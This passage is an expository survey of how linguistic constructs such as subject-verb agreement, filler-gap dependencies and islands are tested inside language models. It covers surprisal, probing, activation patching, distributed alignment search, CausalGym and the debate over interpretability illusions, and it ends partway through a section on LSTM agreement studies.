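# Linguistic theory as a source of hypotheses about how language models process syntax

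## Grammatical constructs as hypotheses about networks

Linguists use grammatical constructs to explain why speakers accept some sentences and reject others. These constructs include categories such as "subject", relations such as agreement, and trees that show which words belong together. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to produce grammatical text without anyone programming these constructs into them. Since about 2016, researchers have treated the constructs as hypotheses about what the networks learn. For example, English verbs agree with their subjects, so a network that gets English verbs right may contain a representation of "the subject is plural". Researchers can look for this representation, alter it, and see whether the verb changes. Whatever they find, the network may get the verbs right some other way, or the method used to find the construct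 may have introduced it.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. In Futrell's (2026) example, a model given the context "Colorless green ideas" might give "sleep" a probability of 0.3, "are" 0.2, "live" 0.1 and "magically" 0.02. Training adjusts the network's weights to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text, without explicitly using categories such as subject or verb.

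Activations are the numbers a network computes for each input on the way from the context to the probabilities. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design before transformers replaced it, reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. When it reaches the verb, anything it has retained about the subject has to be in that list or in the memory cell that accompanies it. If the grammatical hypothesis is right, some of those numbers should hold "singular" or "plural" from the subject until the verb.

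A transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, keeps a separate running vector for each word position, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector begins as a representation of the word itself, and each layer adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into word probabilities. A verb's form could depend on an attention head that brings in the grammatical number of a noun several words back. Causal transformers, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, use only the words to the left, while bidirectional ones, such as Google's BERT, fill in a hidden word from the context on both sides.

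### Four constructs and the shortcuts that mimic them

In subject-verb agreement, the verb matches its subject in grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because the main noun of the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call an intervening noun of the other number an attractor. A network that uses the grammatical subject would represent it as plural, keep that information through "to the cabinet", and favour "are". A network that agrees with the nearest noun would favour "is". Both networks would choose "greets" after "The boy", and English subjects are so frequently next to their verbs that the nearest-noun rule would often give the right verb in ordinary text.

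A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase to the empty position where readers interpret it. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the filler "what" is the object of "find", and the gap is the empty object position after the verb. Replacing "what" with "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical, because nothing fills the gap. A network that uses the dependency would assign a higher probability to a gap after reading "what", and a low probability to an ordinary object such as "the keys" after "find". A network that tracks only short word sequences would predict the same continuation after "many waiters find" in both versions. However, a network could also pass this test with a cruder rule, that any earlier "what" allows a missing object anywhere later.

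Islands can distinguish a network that has learned the limits on displacement from one that follows a cruder rule and predicts a gap after any earlier "what". An island is a structure out of which a phrase cannot normally be displaced, such as a clause that begins with "because". English speakers reject "What did the waiters complain because the cook dropped?", even though they can work out what it would mean. A network that has learned this restriction would predict an ordinary object after "dropped", as if the sentence had no "what" in it, while a network following the cruder rule would still predict a gap.

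A dependency tree covers a whole sentence, linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet open the door", "keys" and "door" depend on "open", while "cabinet" depends on "keys". ("To" depends on "cabinet" in one common convention; others differ.) So "cabinet" and "open" are next to each other in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree. If a network uses trees, its internal representation should place words according to the tree, and altering the tree in that representation should alter the network's predictions. A network could instead take a shortcut and relate words by how close they are and how often they occur together. This would recover a good many dependencies, since many of them link neighbouring words, so it is easy to find apparent trees in a network that doesn't use them.

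### Surprisal and minimal pairs

Researchers usually measure a model's predictions with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In Futrell's illustration, "sleep" has a probability of 0.3 and a surprisal of about 1.7 bits, while "magically" has a probability of 0.02 and a surprisal of about 5.6 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

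A grammatical sentence can have higher surprisal than an ungrammatical one, because a string's probability depends on word frequency, length and plausibility as well as grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald 2026), a position paper first circulated in January 2025, cites an example from GPT-2: the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup>, and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Noam Chomsky made a related point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, arguing that any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds. Modern models have proved that prediction wrong, though by a modest margin. For a pair built on the same pattern,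 "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" and its reversal, Futrell gives GPT-2 probabilities of about 2<sup>−90</sup> and 2<sup>−93</sup>.

Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property under study. For example, they give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Both verbs are equally plausible, and a model that sees fewer than five words at a time cannot succeed, because its window cannot hold both "keys" and the verb. Since "is" may be more common than "are" overall, researchers also cross singular and plural subjects with singular and plural verbs. In the GPT-2 results that Futrell and Mahowald present, the correct verb was always more probable after plural subjects, but only in 79% of cases after singular ones; people score 85% on the task. When the comparison instead kept the verb the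 same and changed the subject, the verb was more probable after the matching subject in every case for "is" and in 95% of cases for "are". The apparent weakness with singular subjects therefore came largely from the choice of comparison.

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor substitute for measuring surprisal. Lupyan writes in the commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that surprisal reveals grammaticality in base models (those trained only to predict text), but that these models appear unable to judge grammaticality explicitly.

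A network that succeeds on minimal pairs may still be using shortcuts. The pair about Brett and the waiters comes from BLiMP, a widely used benchmark of English minimal pairs, and a simple model that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of it. A better design controls the training data. In an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which subject and verb were always adjacent, so that "agree with the subject" and "agree with the preceding noun" fitted the data equally well. On new sentences with an attractor, the networks preferred the verb that matched the subject. This is good evidence about how a network generalises, and it narrows the range of possible mechanisms, but it does not identify which one the network uses.

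### Four grades of evidence

Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sorts the research by method into behavioural, probing and interventional studies. Sorting it by claim is more useful for judging whether a model uses a construct. Researchers tend to conflate four claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that researchers can decode the property from the activations. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from a network's internal activations. In this case, the probe predicts from the vector at "cabinet" whether the subject was singular or plural. If it succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the vector contains the information in some form, but the network may never use it. A vector retains a lot of information about the words that went into it, and a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from that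 information.

Researchers then ablate a unit (set it to zero) or erase the information that the probe found. If agreement gets worse, something at that place mattered, but it may not have been number. Damage to a component that many computations share will hurt agreement along with everything else, so a convincing ablation has to leave unrelated abilities intact. A result where agreement doesn't get worse is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

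A network causally uses a construct if changing the construct's internal representation changes the network's predictions in the way the theory implies. The basic tool for testing this is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another sentence. For example, changing "plural" to "singular" at the right place should shift the prediction from "are" to "is" and leave the rest roughly unchanged. This is a much more demanding test than making the model worse, because the theory fixes the direction of the change in advance. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, includes the warning that a patch may activate dormant pathways that play no part in the network's normal operation.

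The last claim is that the same internal variable serves new words and new constructions. Suppose researchers find a direction in activation space that switches the verb after "key" and "keys". If it also works for nouns they did not use to find it, for invented nouns, and for verbs inside relative clauses, the label "subject number" becomes more plausible. If it works only for the original template, the label is too broad. Generality matters even more for filler-gap dependencies, because many linguists analyse questions and relative clauses as instances of one dependency, while a network might handle each with separate machinery. The survey's central test for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, is whether it holds across different words and structures or only solves a narrow benchmark.

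### Why borrow from linguistics, and why be wary

An experimenter can use a grammatical construct to decide what to vary, what to hold constant and what outcome to expect. Without the notion of a subject, an experimenter with millions of activations would have no reason to compare the run on "keys" with the run on "key" and ignore "cabinet". In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on the position paper, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that anyone explaining language in a brain or a model must use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". They contrast this with the view, which they find among AI researchers, that a large model may be too complicated for any explanation a human could follow.

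Futrell and Mahowald do not expect to find a tidy grammar inside a language model. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that is useful because it compresses and predicts, whatever lies underneath. Dennett's example is a race of aliens who predict human movements from atomic physics alone and never notice that the human wants coffee. "Grammatical subject" may relate to a network's activations as "wanting coffee" relates to atoms, with messy and varied underlying processes that match the concept only noisily. This is a sensible account of why linguistic theory can survive a failure to find its categories in a network. Such a failure would still count against the separate claim that this network represents and uses subjects, which can be false without changing the grammar of English.

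Futrell and Mahowald justify expecting a match by appealing to the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so systems that solve it will resemble one another. Their precedent is vision, where networks trained to recognise objects developed stages that correspond to those of the primate visual system. Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, doubts that the principle carries over to language, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. He points out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Resnik is discussing the comparison with human minds, but his objection applies equally to a linguist's analysis, because a network could perform well on agreement without using the mechanism the analysis describes.

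Harsher critics, such as Bolhuis and colleagues, reject the enterprise. They call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic systems that learn from strings of words, whereas human language rests on a system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this conclusion does not follow, because a probabilistic grammar can be hierarchical and a system that learns from strings can acquire hidden structure. Their logic is right, but whether a given network has acquired such structure is still an empirical question. A subtler objection compares neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, which could approximate any planetary path and so did not explain any of them. This objection has force against arguments based on behaviour alone. Studying the network's internals partly answers it by providing evidence about how the model gets its results.

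Futrell and Mahowald caution that an overly expressive method can find structure that is not there. A flexible probe or a trained intervention is itself a learner, and given enough freedom it can fit a linguist's category to activations that do not contain it in any useful sense. Testing only one analysis is a related problem, because a researcher who trains a probe on dependency trees does not learn whether a rival analysis would have fit better. This weakens an inference in the thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which describes it as encouraging that models form abstractions similar to those of linguists because this suggests the proposed abstraction may be the "correct" one. *Large language models have learned to use language* objects to judging models by their fit to one theory of language, calling this "self-serving and unscientific". A negative result may reflect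 a problem with the theory, the model, or the experiment that connects them.

### The record so far

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of syntax in transformers, covering 337 articles and 3,074 individual results up to 31 July 2025. It excludes LSTMs, and therefore the early experiments on recurrent networks. Most of the work is on dependency and constituency structure, agreement, parts of speech, hierarchical structure and word order, and little is on filler-gap dependencies, negation or pronoun reference. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. About 69% of the articles test only English.

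In behavioural tests, models' accuracy varies by grammatical construct. Across the articles that report BLiMP scores, where chance is 50%, the median model exceeds 85% on every kind of agreement but stays below 75% on islands and on negative polarity items (words such as "ever" that need a licensing context such as negation). The best model equals or beats people in 7 of the 11 categories compared. Outside the benchmarks, in 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages, accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with each step up in a language's digital resources.

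Studies of the networks' internals report results that are more uniform, and suspiciously so. Of 147 articles that use probes, 85% report recovering syntactic information, and the rate hardly differs between constructs that models handle well and those they handle badly. If probing measured the information models can use, the rate should be higher for the constructs they handle well. Graichen and colleagues observe that this mismatch suggests probing alone is not a reliable guide to use. Of 140 articles on internal mechanisms, 79% claim clear support for syntactic knowledge. Those verdicts are the researchers' own, and journals and conferences favour positive results. Graichen and colleagues wanted to combine the mechanistic findings for each construct, but the groups of studies were too small and too dissimilar to compare.

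Only 19% of the studies intervene on a network. The rest are observational and can show at most that the network contains the relevant information or that its behaviour fits the hypothesis. Even for agreement, the most studied of the constructs that concern particular words, the survey reports that performance often drops on rare or invented words, the cases that would distinguish a general rule from a store of familiar combinations.

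## How a grammatical hypothesis is tested inside a network

The claim that a network represents the subject's number is too vague to test by intervention, because it does not specify how the verb should change when a researcher changes the network's activations. Researchers therefore rewrite the claim as a small algorithm in which the subject's number is a variable. They look for activations that correspond to this variable, swap them between two sentences, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

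### From a construct to a variable

For agreement, the algorithm first sets a variable, NUMBER, to singular or plural based on the subject, then uses NUMBER to choose "is" or "are". An alternative algorithm differs only in setting NUMBER from the noun nearest the verb.

An algorithm like this also determines how its output changes when someone changes one of its variables. On "The author near the senators", NUMBER is singular. If a researcher replaces it with the value it takes on "The authors near the senators", the algorithm outputs "are", although the sentence still contains "author". Under the rival algorithm, the output would not change, because "senators" is the nearest noun in both sentences. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention.

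An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with arithmetic. Suppose a network adds three numbers without error, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the stored sum would be 4 and the output 9. On 4, 5, 6, the stored sum would be 9 and the output 15. To test the hypothesis, a researcher picks a hidden unit that might hold the sum and copies its value from the second run into the first. An output of 9 + 5 = 14, which neither run produces by itself, is evidence that the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers. A network that added the last two numbers first would give the same answers but would not need such a unit.

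If the network and the algorithm agree under every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. It is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a network can get every input right and still fail many of the swaps. Linguistics and cognitive science are natural sources of candidate algorithms, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on the same theory to answer the philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

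On this account, "the network uses subject number" means that swapping some set of its activations has the same effect as swapping the value of NUMBER. The definition doesn't specify which activations may count or how a researcher may combine them, and most disputes over these methods concern those choices.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest intervention, but the hypothesis implies only that it should make agreement worse, and backup components can prevent even that. NUMBER is either singular or plural, and zero corresponds to neither, so setting a unit to zero might push the network towards "is", towards "are", or into a state that no sentence produces.

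Activation patching uses a value that the network computed itself. It takes three runs:

1. The researcher runs the network on the source sentence, "The authors near the senators", and stores one activation, for example the residual stream at "senators" after the tenth layer.
2. The researcher runs it on the base sentence, "The author near the senators", and records the probabilities of "is" and "are".
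3. The researcher runs the base sentence again with the stored activation in place of the original. The later layers then compute from the mixture.

If the preference shifts from "is" towards "are", information that depends on the subject's number passes through that place. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction treats several other techniques as versions of the same test in which a single variable lies between input and output. These include causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component, and methods that erase what a probe has found.

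A successful patch is more informative at a later word or in a later layer. Before the first layer, the vector at "author" is the word's own representation, so replacing it amounts to typing "authors", and the verb will change whatever the mechanism is. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) gives a reason to expect successful patches in later layers. The residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next, so a feature of the input that affects the output must be present at some word position in every layer. Researchers can trace the feature's route by patching every layer and position in turn.

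Patching the whole vector still doesn't isolate grammatical number, because the vector at "senators" contains whatever information the network has gathered about the sentence so far. The two sentences differ only in the number of "author", but a plural subject also means that several people are near the senators, and the patch carries over that information too. To test grammatical number in particular, a researcher has to change only part of the vector.

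### Swapping one direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by assuming that the network stores a feature as a direction in activation space. A feature with two values needs only one direction, and the one-dimensional version of DAS replaces an activation with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b is the activation from the base sentence, s is the activation at the matching position in the source sentence, and a is a unit vector that gives the direction. The product b·a measures how far b extends along a. The formula replaces that amount with s·a, the corresponding amount for s.

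Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with b = (2, 1), s = (−1, 3) and a = (0.8, −0.6). Then b·a = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and s·a = −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6. The difference is −3.6, so we add −3.6a = (−2.88, 2.16) to b and get (−0.88, 3.16). Along a, the new activation has the source's value, −2.6. Along the perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8), it keeps b's value, 2, whereas patching the whole vector would have replaced this with the source's value, 1.8. The swap therefore preserves whatever the network stores in that second direction. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the formula changes them along only one direction.

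The researcher finds the direction a by training. DAS starts with a random direction and, with the network's weights frozen, adjusts it until the swap makes the source sentence's verb as probable as possible. Arora and colleagues train on 400 sentence pairs for each task and evaluate on 100 others. The training objective rewards any direction that changes the output in the required way and has no grammatical terms, so the label "subject number" comes entirely from the researcher's choice of sentence pairs.

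### Scoring a swap

Interchange intervention accuracy counts only the swaps that change the network's top choice. ODDS, the score that Arora and colleagues use, also registers partial movement:

ODDS = ln [ (p(base word) / p(source word)) × (p′(source word) / p′(base word)) ]

Here p is the probability before the intervention and p′ the probability after it, both on the base sentence. Suppose the network gives "is" 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.6 after it. The two ratios are 0.8/0.1 = 8 and 0.6/0.2 = 3, so ODDS is ln(8 × 3) = ln 24, about 3.2. A score of zero means the swap did not change the ratio of the two words' probabilities, and a negative score means it strengthened the original preference.

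ODDS can be high even when the network still prefers the original verb. If the network starts at 0.9 for "is" and 0.01 for "are", and the swap changes these to 0.6 and 0.3, ODDS is ln 45, about 3.8. That is higher than in the first example, but "is" remains more probable. If a network starts out very confident, its odds can shift further without changing the preferred verb, so ODDS is better for comparing places or methods within one network than for deciding whether a swap has succeeded.

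Researchers also have to combine scores from many layers and word positions. Arora and colleagues take the best word position in each layer and average over the layers. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), a later study of questions, relative clauses and similar constructions, takes the best layer at each position. Picking the best of many scores could make a useless direction look better than it is, but in practice the effect is small, since random directions in CausalGym score between 0.01 and 0.05 on average.

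### CausalGym and the arbitrary labels

CausalGym is a benchmark for methods of finding directions. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, a collection of English tests that compare surprisal between versions of a sentence. Each SyntaxGym test has fewer than 50 items, too few to train a method on, so Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates and recombined their parts. They also dropped the ungrammatical versions, leaving pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and require different next words, such as the two sentences about the author and the senators.

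They ran the tasks on Pythia, a family of transformers that all learned from the same text in the same order, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest chooses the right word 62% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the largest 89%. Seven methods each supplied a direction for the swap:

- DAS trains the direction on the network's output.
- A linear probe learns to tell the two classes of sentence apart from their activations, and its weights serve as the direction.
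- The difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also corrects this difference for the spread of the activations.
- Principal component analysis and k-means clustering look for the main variation or grouping without using the labels.
- A random direction serves as the baseline.

DAS performed best in every model, by a wide margin. It is also the only one of the seven methods that has access to the network's output during training, so its lead may come from steering the output rather than from finding what the network uses.

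Researchers using probes had already faced a similar problem, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a check. The researcher assigns labels arbitrarily and trains the same probe to predict them. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 95%, its success on parts of speech would be weak evidence that the network represents them.

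Arora and colleagues built the equivalent for interventions by keeping the sentence pairs and replacing the words that the network should predict with "dog" and "give". In the gender agreement task, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Gender agreement does not lead a network to predict "dog" after a masculine subject, so a direction that can be used to produce "dog" there cannot be part of the mechanism for agreement. Selectivity is the ODDS on the real task minus the ODDS on the arbitrary one.

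| Method | ODDS, 14M model | Selectivity, 14M model | ODDS, 6.9B model | Selectivity, 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

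By selectivity, the probe overtakes DAS at 160 million parameters and stays ahead in every larger model. The probe is trained only on the two classes of sentence, which are the same in both versions of the task, and not on the words the network should predict, so its direction cannot adapt to "dog" and "give". DAS trains a new direction for the new words and finds one that works. A large ODDS from DAS therefore shows that a single direction at that place can control the output, but not that the network normally controls its output that way.

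The DAS result is still useful once selectivity is taken into account. Arora and colleagues also used the method to trace how a negative polarity item is licensed, in pairs such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which allows "any", and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which calls for "some". In the 1-billion-parameter model, the position where a swap works best moves from "that" in the early layers to "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in the late layers, as if information about the negation were passed along the sentence. This route forms in stages during training. At step 1,000 the information goes directly from the first word to the main verb, and the route includes "has" by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. DAS and the probe largely agree on which positions matter, although the probe was trained without the output words, so the location of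 an effect is better supported than its size. However, DAS also found some effect in the untrained model, which had no mechanism to find.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can succeed without changing the variable that the network uses. Swapping along a direction works only if the activation along it differs between the two sentences and a change along it can affect the output. A single direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

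A toy network with three hidden units copies its input. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is always zero.

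If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) respectively. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. To swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the formula for one-dimensional DAS adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also correct, even though the third unit still holds 1. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs and the second supplied the influence on the output, but the network ordinarily uses neither unit.

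Transformers have plenty of room for this effect. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward block expands a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units and then compresses it, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence names two people and breaks off just as one of them is giving something away. The model has to supply the other person's name as the recipient. Earlier work on the circuit for this task had found that the attention heads responsible pass along the position of the name to avoid, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 adds nothing significant.

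DAS nevertheless found a direction in that block. Swapping along it removed 46.7% of the model's average preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, whereas swapping the entire block increased the preference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues deleted the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Deleting the disconnected part of that direction reduced the effect only to 127.5%. Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so fewer directions there have no effect on the output. Arora and colleagues and Boguraev and colleagues both intervene on the residual stream, so their results are less exposed to this problem than results from inside feed-forward blocks.

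Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs produce, and that these can overlap with directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They show this by applying the deletion test to the third unit of the toy network, which the network uses to compute its output. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect survives.

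That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, which is how Makelov and colleagues define theirs. With the remainder rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it would weaken their case. Rescaling doesn't make the test work either, because the direction made from the first two units then passes too. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction feeds it, and both remainders lie along that direction. The example therefore cannot show whether the deletion test separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in the toy network is artificial, because rotating the hidden units makes the suspect direction take the third unit's role.

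The objections to the experiments on GPT-2 are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, whereas successful uses of DAS reach figures like 85%. They also argue that a measure of lost preference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the intervention lowers this to 0.5025, half the preference is gone but the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a component responsible for half the shift matters even if it never flips an answer alone. Wu and colleagues also fault a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one memorised answer, and many directions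 may do that.

The two groups got similar measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% in the original. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of the version of Makelov's paper published in 2024. A test of grammar that swaps activity along one direction also needs to swap the whole component for comparison. If only the first swap changes the output, it may have opened a route that the network does not use.

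### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS considers only straight directions, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) links the network to the algorithm through an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates and maps the result back. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged and uses individual units as the coordinates. A linear map rotates the activations, as DAS does. A non-linear map can bend them in any reversible way, and Sutter and colleagues implement it with a reversible neural network.

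They prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that computes a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
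- The network solves the task.

If a hidden state identifies the input, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can produce a hidden state that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. All the grammar is then in the map. The nearest-noun rule and the subject rule would both fit a network perfectly on sentences where they give the same verb, even if the network followed neither rule.

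Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice. They aligned Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for indirect object identification whose single variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the non-linear maps reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. On the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task around step 3,000, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly with the model's performance on the task.

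That pattern seems to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this intuition but say they cannot formalise it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution themselves. CausalGym's results with arbitrary labels suggest the same about a far more restricted map, one that uses a single direction.

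The non-linear map had low accuracy on the test set when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a given set of inputs, so a map fitted to particular words may not work on others. DAS directions for filler-gap dependencies, which are linear, have also failed on new vocabulary.

Sutter and colleagues compare the situation to the earlier debate about probes, which produced several remedies, including control tasks and measures of how complex a probe has to be, but no agreement. They advise researchers who have reason to think a feature is linear to use linear maps. Other researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

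### Whether linguistic theory can restrict the maps

Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose taking the missing restriction from linguistics by allowing only maps onto subspaces that are consistent with descriptive linguistic rules. They also recommend testing each candidate for necessity and sufficiency and measuring how localised it is. Their examples come from phonology, the study of sound patterns. An "n" before "g" becomes "ŋ", the sound at the end of "sing", so "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge", while "sen" plus "de" stays "sende". If a model encodes this rule as a feature, switching the feature off in the first case should produce "senge", and switching it on in the second should produce "seŋde". Neither change should affect "kitapta", which has no "n". The position paper reports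 no experiments, so the proposal has to be judged by the failures it would have prevented.

A linguistic rule covers a whole category of words, so a map that is consistent with the rule has to work for nouns or names outside its training set. This requirement would have ruled out some of the non-linear maps, including Sutter and colleagues' map, which failed on such words. Ordinary good practice leads to the same requirement, however, and Wu and colleagues ask for separate training and test examples without appealing to linguistics.

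Testing only hypotheses that linguistic theory supports would not have caught the suspect direction in the toy network. That direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, and the rule restricts inputs and outputs but not which hidden units carry the information. Detecting the problem requires knowing how the network is wired. The rule also does not solve the problem of arbitrary labels. It would exclude a hypothesis that links a subject's number to "dog", since no theory of English does, but the procedure that found a direction for "dog" and "give" is the same one that finds a direction for "is" and "are". Similarly, a flexible enough map can fit a plausible grammatical algorithm to an untrained network, so a researcher still needs to run the search on a random network as a baseline.

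Linguistic theory is more useful for choosing the sentences. In the CausalGym template for agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so a direction that encodes the number of the first noun would pass every swap. Theory distinguishes the subject from the first noun in a sentence such as "Near the senators, the author", where the first noun is plural but the verb must be singular. It also predicts that changing the subject's number should not affect "can" or "wrote", because neither varies with the subject, just as changing the rule for "n" should not affect "kitapta".

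Boguraev and colleagues use linguistic theory to choose controls when they test whether several filler-gap constructions share a mechanism. One control is subject-verb agreement, which links words over a similar distance but involves no gap. The other has the same next words as some of the filler-gap tasks, a full stop or "him", but they follow intransitive and transitive verbs. This guards against a direction that merely promotes a full stop. The theory predicts that a direction for gaps will transfer little or not at all to either control. A direction that only steers the output could fail this test by transferring.

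## Subject number in an LSTM language model

In 2019, researchers analysed an English LSTM and found that two of its 1,300 units stored the subject's number until the verb. Their study built on three years of behavioural tests, which had supplied the network and the kinds of sentence to test, and shown which shortcuts the researchers would have to rule out.

### Agreement with and without grammatical training

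In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) first made the task as easy as possible. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and used 9% of them to train an LSTM with 50 hidden units to classify the missing verb as singular or plural. The network was wrong in 0.83% of the test sentences. Most of those sentences are easy, though, since a second LSTM that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong in 4.2% of them.

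The full network's error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject. With four attractors in a row, the full network's error rate reached 17.6%, while the noun-only network's reached up to 84%. The full network was therefore using information from the other words. It depended heavily on small grammatical words such as "that". With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when such a word introduced the clause and 25% when none did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

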